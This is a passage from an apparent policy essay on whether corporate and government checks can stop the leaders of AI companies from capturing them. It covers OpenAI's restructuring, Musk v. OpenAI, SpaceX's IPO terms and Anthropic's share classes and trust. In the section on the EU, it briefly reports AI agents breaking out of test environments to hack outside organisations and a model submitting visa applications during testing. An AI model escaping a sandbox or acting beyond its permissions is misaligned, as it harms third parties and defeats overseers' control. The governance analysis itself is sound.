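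### Who may sue, and over what

*Schnell* and *Blasius* protect votes, but most of the steps a leader might take to capture a project do not affect a vote. Restricting access to a model, choosing the safety committee's chair and shutting out auditors are all business decisions. A judge would start by presuming that the company made them honestly, and a shareholder who objected would have to show something like self-dealing or bad faith. Even an independent judge would therefore probably approve the whole sequence.

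Directors also owe the duties that judges enforce to a small group, namely the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company, directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but Delaware's statute expressly gives the beneficiaries of that purpose no claim. Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

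At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its shareholders would have needed about $17 billion worth of stock to bring such a case while the company remained private. A stock market listing would lower that threshold to $2 million. Even if shareholders met the threshold, the statute protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that had considered a risk and accepted it would nearly always meet that standard.

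Charities have no shareholders, so the law relies mainly on the state attorney general to enforce their purpose. Attorneys general can investigate, sue, and object to a charity's plans for its assets. Voters elect them in Delaware and California, and so have an indirect say over any AI company that a charity controls.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, with the non-profit reduced to a shareholder. Five months later, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, it announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

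The company completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose it in exchange for several commitments:

- The foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.
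- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation and can halt the release of a model. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Here public officials did what a constitutional court does when it blocks an amendment. A company was about to remove its most important check by lawful means, and two attorneys general with power over charities had enough leverage to keep the check in place. They also moved the safety committee, which acts as a referee, out of the direct control of the company's board.

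This protection is weaker than the list suggests, because nearly every director of the foundation was also a director of the company at the time of the agreement. The commitments required only two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. The foundation could dismiss the company's board, but its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. The attorneys general also had this leverage only because OpenAI's founders had started a charity, and would have had no comparable power over Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, another public benefit corporation, relies on a special class of shares to protect its purpose, so no charity regulator can enforce that purpose.

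### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to have a court undo its move to a for-profit structure. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control and wanted to weaken a competitor of his own company, xAI.

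The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors were asked only about the time limits, so nobody ruled on whether the restructuring had betrayed the charity. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

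Time limits make gradual change particularly hard to challenge in court. Musk argued that the time limit should run from when he discovered the alleged misconduct, but the jury unanimously rejected this, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. If each small step has its own time limit, it may be too late to challenge the early steps by the time the pattern becomes clear, yet a person who sues at the first step has little to complain about. In *Schnell*, the lower court and the dissenting chief justice thought that Chris-Craft's shareholders had sued too late, although they did so five days after learning of the new meeting date. The majority disagreed because shareholders have no duty to anticipate unfair conduct.

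It also matters who the plaintiff is. The only person to get OpenAI's change of purpose before a jury was one of the richest people in the world, with a rival company and an old grudge, and OpenAI's lawyers used the rivalry and the grudge in its defense. Someone without those motives would probably have lacked the money to sue, or a donation large enough to base a claim on.

### Choosing the court

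A company cannot appoint its judges, but it can get different judges and different corporate law by reincorporating in another state. This is the closest thing in company law to packing a court, and it is mostly paperwork, since the offices and staff can stay where they are.

Gevurtz describes how early American statutes limited the capital a company could raise, and how courts stopped companies from owning shares in one another. These limits collapsed after the Civil War as states competed for revenue from incorporation. This history slightly weakens his point about outside judges, because Delaware has a large stake in keeping companies from leaving, even though its judges have no stake in a contest for the board of Atlas.

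Tesla, the carmaker that Musk runs, shows how a company can use that stake. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk had controlled the process by which Tesla's board set his pay, and she cancelled the award, then the largest ever at a public company. Tesla reincorporated in Texas the same year. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025, but only because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, and it awarded one dollar to the shareholder who had sued (The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026)).

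Delaware had meanwhile changed its law in 2025 to make it easier for a controlling shareholder to do deals with the company. For most such deals, a judge no longer reviews whether the terms were fair if either a committee of independent directors or a vote of the other shareholders approved them. Natalia Renta of the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2025, in *Who Will Control AI?*) attributes the changes to threats by Musk and by Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, to incorporate elsewhere. Her group campaigns against the changes, while others defended them as a return to predictability. Either way, one or two founders had influenced the law for every company in the state.

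Texas went further that year with Senate Bill 29. It lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3 per cent of the stock. It also presumes that directors acted in good faith and lets companies take away the right to a jury. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up the listing of a company that requires its investors to take securities claims to private arbitration.

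### SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, combined all of these possibilities. It had moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, so anyone who bought shares in its June listing was also buying part of a leading AI developer. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The sale raised $75 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. SpaceX planned to spend part of the money on computing power for AI.

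The terms appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed nine days before trading began:

- **Votes.** The public's class A shares carry one vote each and class B shares carry ten. After the offering, Musk held about 82.4 per cent of the votes. (Press reports of about 85 per cent give his share before it.)
- **Removal.** Class B holders alone elect 51 per cent of the directors. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of the class B shares.
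- **Independence.** Because one person controls the company, stock exchange rules do not require it to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations.
- **Suits on the company's behalf.** These need 3 per cent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Plaintiffs must also prove that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.
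- **Proposals.** A shareholder needs the same 3 per cent, held for six months, to put most proposals to a vote, and must canvass the holders of 67 per cent of the votes.
- **Forum.** Nearly all disputes between shareholders and the company go to the Texas Business Court, without a jury and without class actions. If another court finally refuses to send a case there, it goes to arbitration.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, points out that federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main US law against defrauding investors. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* explains that, on her reading, a defrauded investor would have to lose a predictable argument about jurisdiction under the last provision before arbitration could start. Deminor finances shareholder lawsuits for a share of the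 winnings, so it has an interest in the matter. SpaceX warned investors that judges might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but it also noted that a federal court had upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

In 2025 SpaceX bought about $131 million worth of Cybertrucks from Tesla, another company Musk runs. If a shareholder in a traditional Delaware company thought it had overpaid in a deal like this, they could sue on the company's behalf even with only a few shares, and a judge might examine whether the price was fair. Under SpaceX's terms, probably only Musk owns enough stock to bring such a suit, according to pension fund officials from New York and California.

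In his case against OpenAI, Musk asked a federal court to remove the rival company's chief executive from its board. He lost, and less than four weeks later he listed a company whose shareholders have little ability to ask a court for a similar remedy.

### The defence of these terms

The legal scholar Carliss Chatman argues in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) that such bargains can stand. She describes two philosophies of company law. Delaware lets companies write many of their own rules, but a judge may later find that somebody used them unfairly. She cites *Schnell* as the classic statement of this approach. Texas prefers rules that everyone can read in advance, so a bargain should generally hold if a statute permits it, the company adopts it and investors learn of it before they buy. Federal securities law mostly works this way already, because it requires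 companies to disclose risks but does not forbid risky companies from selling shares. She argues that those who think SpaceX's terms go too far should identify which terms public markets ought to prohibit.

Investors accepted the bargain, and the shares closed 19 per cent above the offer price on the first day. Chatman concedes that not every shareholder really has a choice, because index funds must buy whatever large companies their index includes, and many public pensions invest through such funds.

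Her defence is fairly strong as an answer to shareholders, who can demand a lower price for shares with weaker rights. It does not cover the other people a powerful AI developer might affect. A shareholder's lawsuit over a leader's misconduct also gives them some protection, but they get no discount to make up for losing it.

### Independent judges with a narrow question

Orbán's government in Hungary also changed who could go to court. Until the end of 2011, anyone could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law without showing personal harm. The new constitution ended that right while the government was filling the bench with its own nominees. Texas's ownership threshold similarly restricts who can bring shareholder suits, and a company that can use it has much less need to choose its judges, because even independent judges can do little about complaints that never reach them.

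Where lawsuits can still proceed, outside courts make some forms of capture harder than they are in a state with a packed judiciary. A chief executive whose shareholders still hold a majority of the votes would struggle to cancel a meeting, rig a board election or issue shares to dilute opponents. Delaware's judges have blocked all of these moves, sometimes within weeks. But a founder with 82 per cent of the votes does not need any of them, and a leader can weaken a safety committee without interfering with a vote. The judges mostly do not examine slow erosion of the kind Bermeo described.

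Lawsuits do make erosion easier to see. Atlas's diary entry became public because the case went to trial. At the trial in Oakland, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023 explained their decision to a jury. Musk lost, but his suit produced sworn testimony that no regulator had obtained in public. Arbitration is normally private, so when a company moves its disputes there, the public loses this source of information and no judge hears the case.

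## What difference does it make that the project is private property?

Political scientists can measure democratic backsliding against citizens' right to share in governing their country. Orbán's party therefore took something from Hungarians when it filled the Constitutional Court with its own nominees. If a founder who holds most of a company's votes dismisses the head of its safety committee, it is much harder to say who has lost what. The founder may have created the post a year earlier, and can reply that owners reorganise their property all the time.

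### What is there to erode?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and gave its seven co-founders special voting rights as part of the offering. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, its leaders had not had extra voting power before. The co-founders own roughly equal and fairly modest stakes, which would have given them limited say once the public held shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out.

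Anthropic's founders have gained power over the other shareholders. The company still looks restrained next to SpaceX, where Musk holds about 82 per cent of the votes, because a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Neither company has declined in the way a democracy can, since neither was ever democratic.

The definition of capture avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require that things were once better, only that overseers can no longer correct a leader. But it assumes that somebody was supposed to oversee the leader, and perhaps nobody was in a company that one person has controlled since its founding. Such a company could become dominant without anyone removing a check, so people watching for removals would see none.

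A company's promises are another baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted a public purpose and set up bodies to protect it, and these arrangements helped them recruit staff and reassure officials. A leader who dismantles the arrangements breaks a commitment to the people who relied on them, even if every step is legal. But this baseline is weaker than a citizen's right, because the company wrote the promise and could write exceptions into it. Whether outsiders have any claim beyond the promise depends on an older argument about whether firms resemble states.

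### Do firms resemble states?

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that anyone who accepts the argument for democracy in states must also accept it for firms. In his view, people who must obey an association's binding decisions have a right to take part in making them, provided that they are on the whole competent to do so. Managers make binding decisions too, since they set employees' tasks and hours and can dismiss those who disobey. Dahl proposed enterprises that their workers would own together and govern with one vote each.

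Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the parallel between firms and states in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016). They answered six objections: that firms and states have different ends, that shareholders own the firm, that workers consent to authority, that workers can leave, that workers lack expertise, and that firms are more fragile than states. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in *Private Government* (2017), where she calls a government private when the people subject to it have no standing to question how it uses its power. By her definition, most American workers live under private government for much of the day, because their employer can fire them for almost any reason, sometimes even for what they say off duty.

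The most common replies appeal to consent and exit. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority. They wrote that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna instead of bread, because either side can end the dealings at any time. Robert Mayer, in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy* (2001), argued that workers choose to work under a manager, whereas most people never chose their state.

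Dahl pointed out that residents can move out of a town, and that nobody thinks this would justify a town without elections. Anderson says that if being free to leave ruled out dictatorship, Mussolini was no dictator, because Italians could emigrate. On ownership, Landemore and Ferreras reply that shareholders own only their shares, which carry certain votes and a claim on profits. The corporation, as a legal person, owns the machines, and nobody owns its workers.

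The objections are strongest when applied to the staff of a leading AI company, because few workers have better alternatives. OpenAI's employees had an offer of new jobs within three days of Altman's dismissal. If the only question were whether those employees should govern OpenAI, the ordinary case for property rights would be a good one.

People who have never worked for the project or bought anything from it have not consented to its authority. If the project dominates, and its decisions affect which jobs survive, how secure hospitals' computers are and what weapons the army can buy, these people cannot avoid the effects. Ownership is a weaker defence of the project's authority over them. Owners have the right to use their property and keep others away from it, but the law has always limited uses that harm neighbours. Few defenders of property rights think that owning a great deal of computing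 equipment gives anyone a right to govern people who do not own any.

Lack of expertise is a stronger objection to public control of an AGI project than to workplace democracy. Landemore and Ferreras can say that workers know their own firm well, but the public does not know how to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the project would have good reasons to keep the details secret. Democracies already handle questions like this through representation. Voters elect the people who appoint the officials who decide where to station nuclear submarines, and they can vote those people out. The public's lack of expertise is therefore a reason for it to act through representatives, and hardly a reason to exclude it.

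Giving the workers a vote, as Dahl proposed, would not do much for outsiders. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. An electorate of that size, with a share in future profits, would look like an oligarchy to everyone else, and it would shrink as AI took over the work. In an earlier book, *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl wrote that letting everyone affected by a government's decisions take part in it was probably the best general rule available, though very hard to apply. Applied to a dominant AGI project, the rule would include nearly everyone.

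If this is right, the baseline moves as the project grows. Dismissing an overseer is ordinary management when the company is one of ten similar firms, but at a dominant project it removes a protection from people who have no other. The owner's legal rights are the same in both cases, and the baseline can move without anyone taking the kind of step that scholars of backsliding look for.

### Who controls Anthropic?

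Anthropic has tried to design its ownership around this problem more elaborately than any other large AI developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

The Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share. The share has no economic value, but it carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues cannot dilute it. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so on Lichtenberg's figures the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company.

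The founders must use the Class F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote it, its votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, so the other shareholders would decide. The share disappears once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If exactly three were left, any two who agreed would control a majority of the general vote.

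Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share. Its trustees are financially disinterested and charged with helping to keep the company to its public purpose. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security analyst Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Class T share does not expire.

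The table shows what each holder can do without help from the others.

| Holder | Class | Can do alone | Cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through the LLC | F (one share) | Decide general votes and choose three directors | Choose or remove the trust's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Choose three directors, and a fourth with a further approval | Vote on general matters, or run the company |
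| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | Sell their shares | Win a general vote that the founders oppose |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | N | Use rights in their contracts | Vote, except where the law requires it |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Nothing | Vote on anything beyond certain limited matters |

Public investors therefore have almost no control. Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. By the standards of the previous section, this resembles SpaceX, but the two companies differ in who could dismiss the chief executive. Only holders of the share class that Musk dominates can remove him at SpaceX, whereas the directors the trust elects at Anthropic could outvote the founders' three directors and replace Dario Amodei.

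That majority is less secure than it looks because one of its seats needs a further approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes this requirement and examines who could enforce the trust's rules in court. Outside shareholders would need to have held at least 10 per cent of a defined pool of votes for a year, and to keep that share throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold, but if all of them were content to let the trust weaken, probably nobody else could challenge this in court.

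An empty board seat had already shown that a check can weaken without anyone attacking it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October 2026. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet appointed a successor. For about five months, therefore, the trust had chosen only three of the six directors, although it was supposed to choose most of the board, and under the charter of the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. Nothing suggests that anyone intended this or used it. Lawyers would still worry, though, if half the seats on a country's constitutional court depended on a committee that had not met.

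The trust also has little part in particular decisions. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to proceed. Sharma reports one important exception. Both the board and the trust must approve if the case for proceeding rests heavily on the argument that other developers' AI is creating the risk anyway, which is the excuse a company in a race would be most tempted to use.

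### Guardians who answer to no one

Trustees who choose their own successors are themselves a small group without an electorate. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a working paper of May 2026, the law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter examine this danger and call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors supply the money, and the guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors, partners and staff who want it to make money. Fried and Reiter accept this, but think guardians may also do too much.

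Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would appoint their own successors and protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever permanently gave the licensee everything needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double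 trouble".

They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. The attempt nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and it ended with Altman back in charge and some of the most safety-minded researchers leaving to found possible competitors.

Two cases are a small sample, and they also support another reading. Both sets of guardians failed because somebody with more practical power reversed their decision. Unilever could go around the directors of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff and investors could make the company unworkable. If the guardians had been harder to defeat, they might have hurt investors and still achieved their aim, which Fried and Reiter agree would have been a success on the guardians' own terms. The two cases are still strong evidence that guardians who act suddenly against people the organisation cannot do without are likely to lose and leave the mission worse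 off.

Overreach by trustees is also a form of capture. If trustees gained firm control of a dominant project, replaced its directors at will and chose one another indefinitely, they would not be removable even if they cared about humanity. Hungary's Constitutional Court shows that an oversight body with no effective supervisor can serve whoever appointed its members.

Anthropic gave a large majority of investors the power to get rid of the guardians, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design, calls it a "failsafe". A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the technology became more powerful. By late 2025 it seems to have reached 85 per cent of the voting power, according to the interpretation of an older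 charter in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Fried and Reiter think this power limits the harm guardians can do and, for the same reason, makes them more likely to do too little.

It is less clear whether the shareholders' power to override the trust survived the listing. According to loops, the charter in force in early October contained no such power, and loops inferred that if it existed, it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic then published the agreement with its October filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This fits Popular AI's account of the Class E shares, which says they give employees a vote on specified protections.

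So the power to override the trust appears to have survived. Before the listing, dissolving the trust took a very large majority of shareholders, most of whom wanted returns. If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs to the founders and their staff, whose decisions the trust is supposed to restrain. Founders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but at Anthropic they would only need to vote.

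The employees' vote can also protect the trust. Founders who wanted to dissolve it could not do so quietly, because they would have to persuade the staff in a ballot on a known question. Such a ballot is close to the scheduled, public moment that slow erosion lacks. It also gives workers a vote of a kind that Dahl might have recognised, even if only on a few matters. Its value depends on how independent the staff are, and most of them own shares that would probably rise in value if the trust stopped delaying releases.

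### What happens when founders keep control?

Special voting shares used to be unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Across all industries, the share was 41 per cent that year, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures Lichtenberg reports.

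These returns do not show that founder control made the companies better. Founders can more easily insist on keeping control when their business is very promising, so these companies may have been stronger to begin with. Three years is also a short time to judge by. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the costs of founder control grow with time. A founder's talent may fade or no longer suit the business, and as founders sell shares they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. They gain nothing by giving up control, so they keep it even when the company would be worth more without them. One of the paper's examples is the media company Viacom, which Sumner Redstone still controlled in his nineties with a small part of the equity, during a court fight over his mental capacity.

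Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose special shares never expired traded at a significant discount to those whose special shares did.

Under the usual arrangement, a founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs at least 9.1 per cent of the equity for a majority, and loses control by selling below that level. The Class F share sets no such minimum for Anthropic's founders. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which is generous but would leave them with much less to lose from a bad decision. The share expires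 when founders leave, so it could last for decades.

All of this research measures value to shareholders. Nobody has measured whether founder control makes a company more likely to ignore its safety staff, and the effect on shareholder value might not predict this. A founder who cannot be outvoted is free to cancel a profitable but dangerous release, which is the usual defence of Anthropic's arrangement, but is equally free to go ahead with it.

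### Does ownership protect a project or expose it?

Lasting control is much easier to secure over private property than over public office. Orbán had to win a two-thirds majority and rewrite the constitution to gain his hold on Hungary. A founder can write a stronger hold into the company's charter before selling any shares, and buyers will accept it. Capture is also much easier to see in a company, because securities law requires it to describe the terms. In October 2026, anyone could read how many votes Anthropic's founders would have.

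Private ownership also gives outside companies power over a project, in ways that have no real parallel in a state. A project runs on chips and data centres that mostly belong to others. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering, and Zinner notes that five of the seven already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no votes, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw promised funds, which deliveries release payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

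Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sale. A leader who had escaped the control of the board, the trust and the shareholders would still have to keep Google, Amazon and Broadcom willing to supply the machines, whereas presidents rarely depend so heavily on foreign suppliers.

Suppliers' rights are a weaker check on capture than they sound. Suppliers want Anthropic to pay its bills, so their conditions push it towards growth, and a revenue target makes a delayed release more expensive. None has promised to switch off a model if, for example, a safety committee loses its chair. Zinner also cautions that the fact that suppliers have these rights does not show that any of them has used them to apply pressure. When Microsoft intervened at OpenAI in 2023, it strengthened Altman's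 position. A supplier's veto would probably matter most in an extreme case, such as a leader openly using the technology against a government that the supplier obeys, and then only while the project still needed the supplier's chips.

The strongest argument for private ownership is that an owner can refuse the demands of an elected government that is backsliding. If the project belonged to the government, it would be one more institution to capture, and a very useful one. In 2026, after a dispute over the limits that Anthropic set on military use of its models, the US Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation. A manager of a government laboratory who imposed the same limits could have been fired.

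Hungary's critical newspapers and broadcasters were also private property, but Orbán's government starved them of advertising until the owners sold. AI companies with millions of customers abroad are harder to deprive of revenue, though one that relied on military contracts might not be. The founders' 50.1 per cent gives Anthropic some further protection, since nobody can buy control of it on the stock market, whether to make it safer or to make it obey a president. It would not protect the company from a legislature that changed the law, and a backsliding government usually controls the legislature.

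## Does a government above the project, or partners within it, make capture harder?

The difference that helps overseers most is that a company, unlike a backsliding state, has a government above it. When Orbán packed Hungary's Constitutional Court, nobody above him could order him to stop. The European Union could withhold money, but it had no police in Budapest and no power to dismiss a prime minister. The chief executive of an AI company is subject to a government with courts and police. A legislature can license the company, fine it, break it up or nationalise it, however many votes the founders hold. Forethought counts government oversight among the safeguards that a project's leader cannot remove alone.

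Governments have used the stronger of these powers rarely, and with difficulty. The US Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, but the company did not split up until 1 January 1984. President Harry Truman moved faster in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to take over an AGI project would probably need a statute too, and Congress would have to pass it in time.

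### What governments could do in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers written specifically for regulating AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission says it can demand information, obtain access to a model and test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission tries technical discussions with companies first and reserves these powers for cases where those discussions fail.

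It may soon use them. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, although the Commission would say only that it was still assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests.

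That exemption matters for capture because the most dangerous steps would probably take place inside the company. A leader who keeps an unreleased model for private use, or trains it to obey one person, has put nothing on the European market. The Act's duties for these models also focus on the risks the models pose and barely cover who controls the company. A chief executive who had escaped the board's control, but whose models passed every test, might not breach any of those duties. The AI Office is also short of staff. The think tank Pour Demain judged its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

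The United States, where the leading Western companies have their headquarters, relied mostly on voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Companies could decline, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

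On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Congress remained deadlocked over legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

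Dates came two months later, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
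- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. Each company hires its own auditor, and a board committee's independence depends on who elects the board. At SpaceX, that is mainly Musk. Company leaders could therefore weaken the accord's checks after building them. But the accord sets a few public dates, and outsiders can notice a missed deadline more easily than a change in who an audit team reports to.

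The task force has also shown some willingness to make demands. It started work in October on a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing prompted its first action, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

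### When the state stops being a check

These powers protect people only while the state is willing and able to use them, and it could lose the will first. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). With eight suppliers, the military can drop one. But if one project pulled far ahead, the other seven would be poor substitutes, and withdrawing the leader's systems would weaken the country's defences. Officials would then have a good-faith reason to overlook a missing auditor. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but the further ahead the leading project is, the more capability they would give up by doing so.

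A project can also shape the rules meant to restrain it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg raised the idea of the accord with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch where the others agreed to it.

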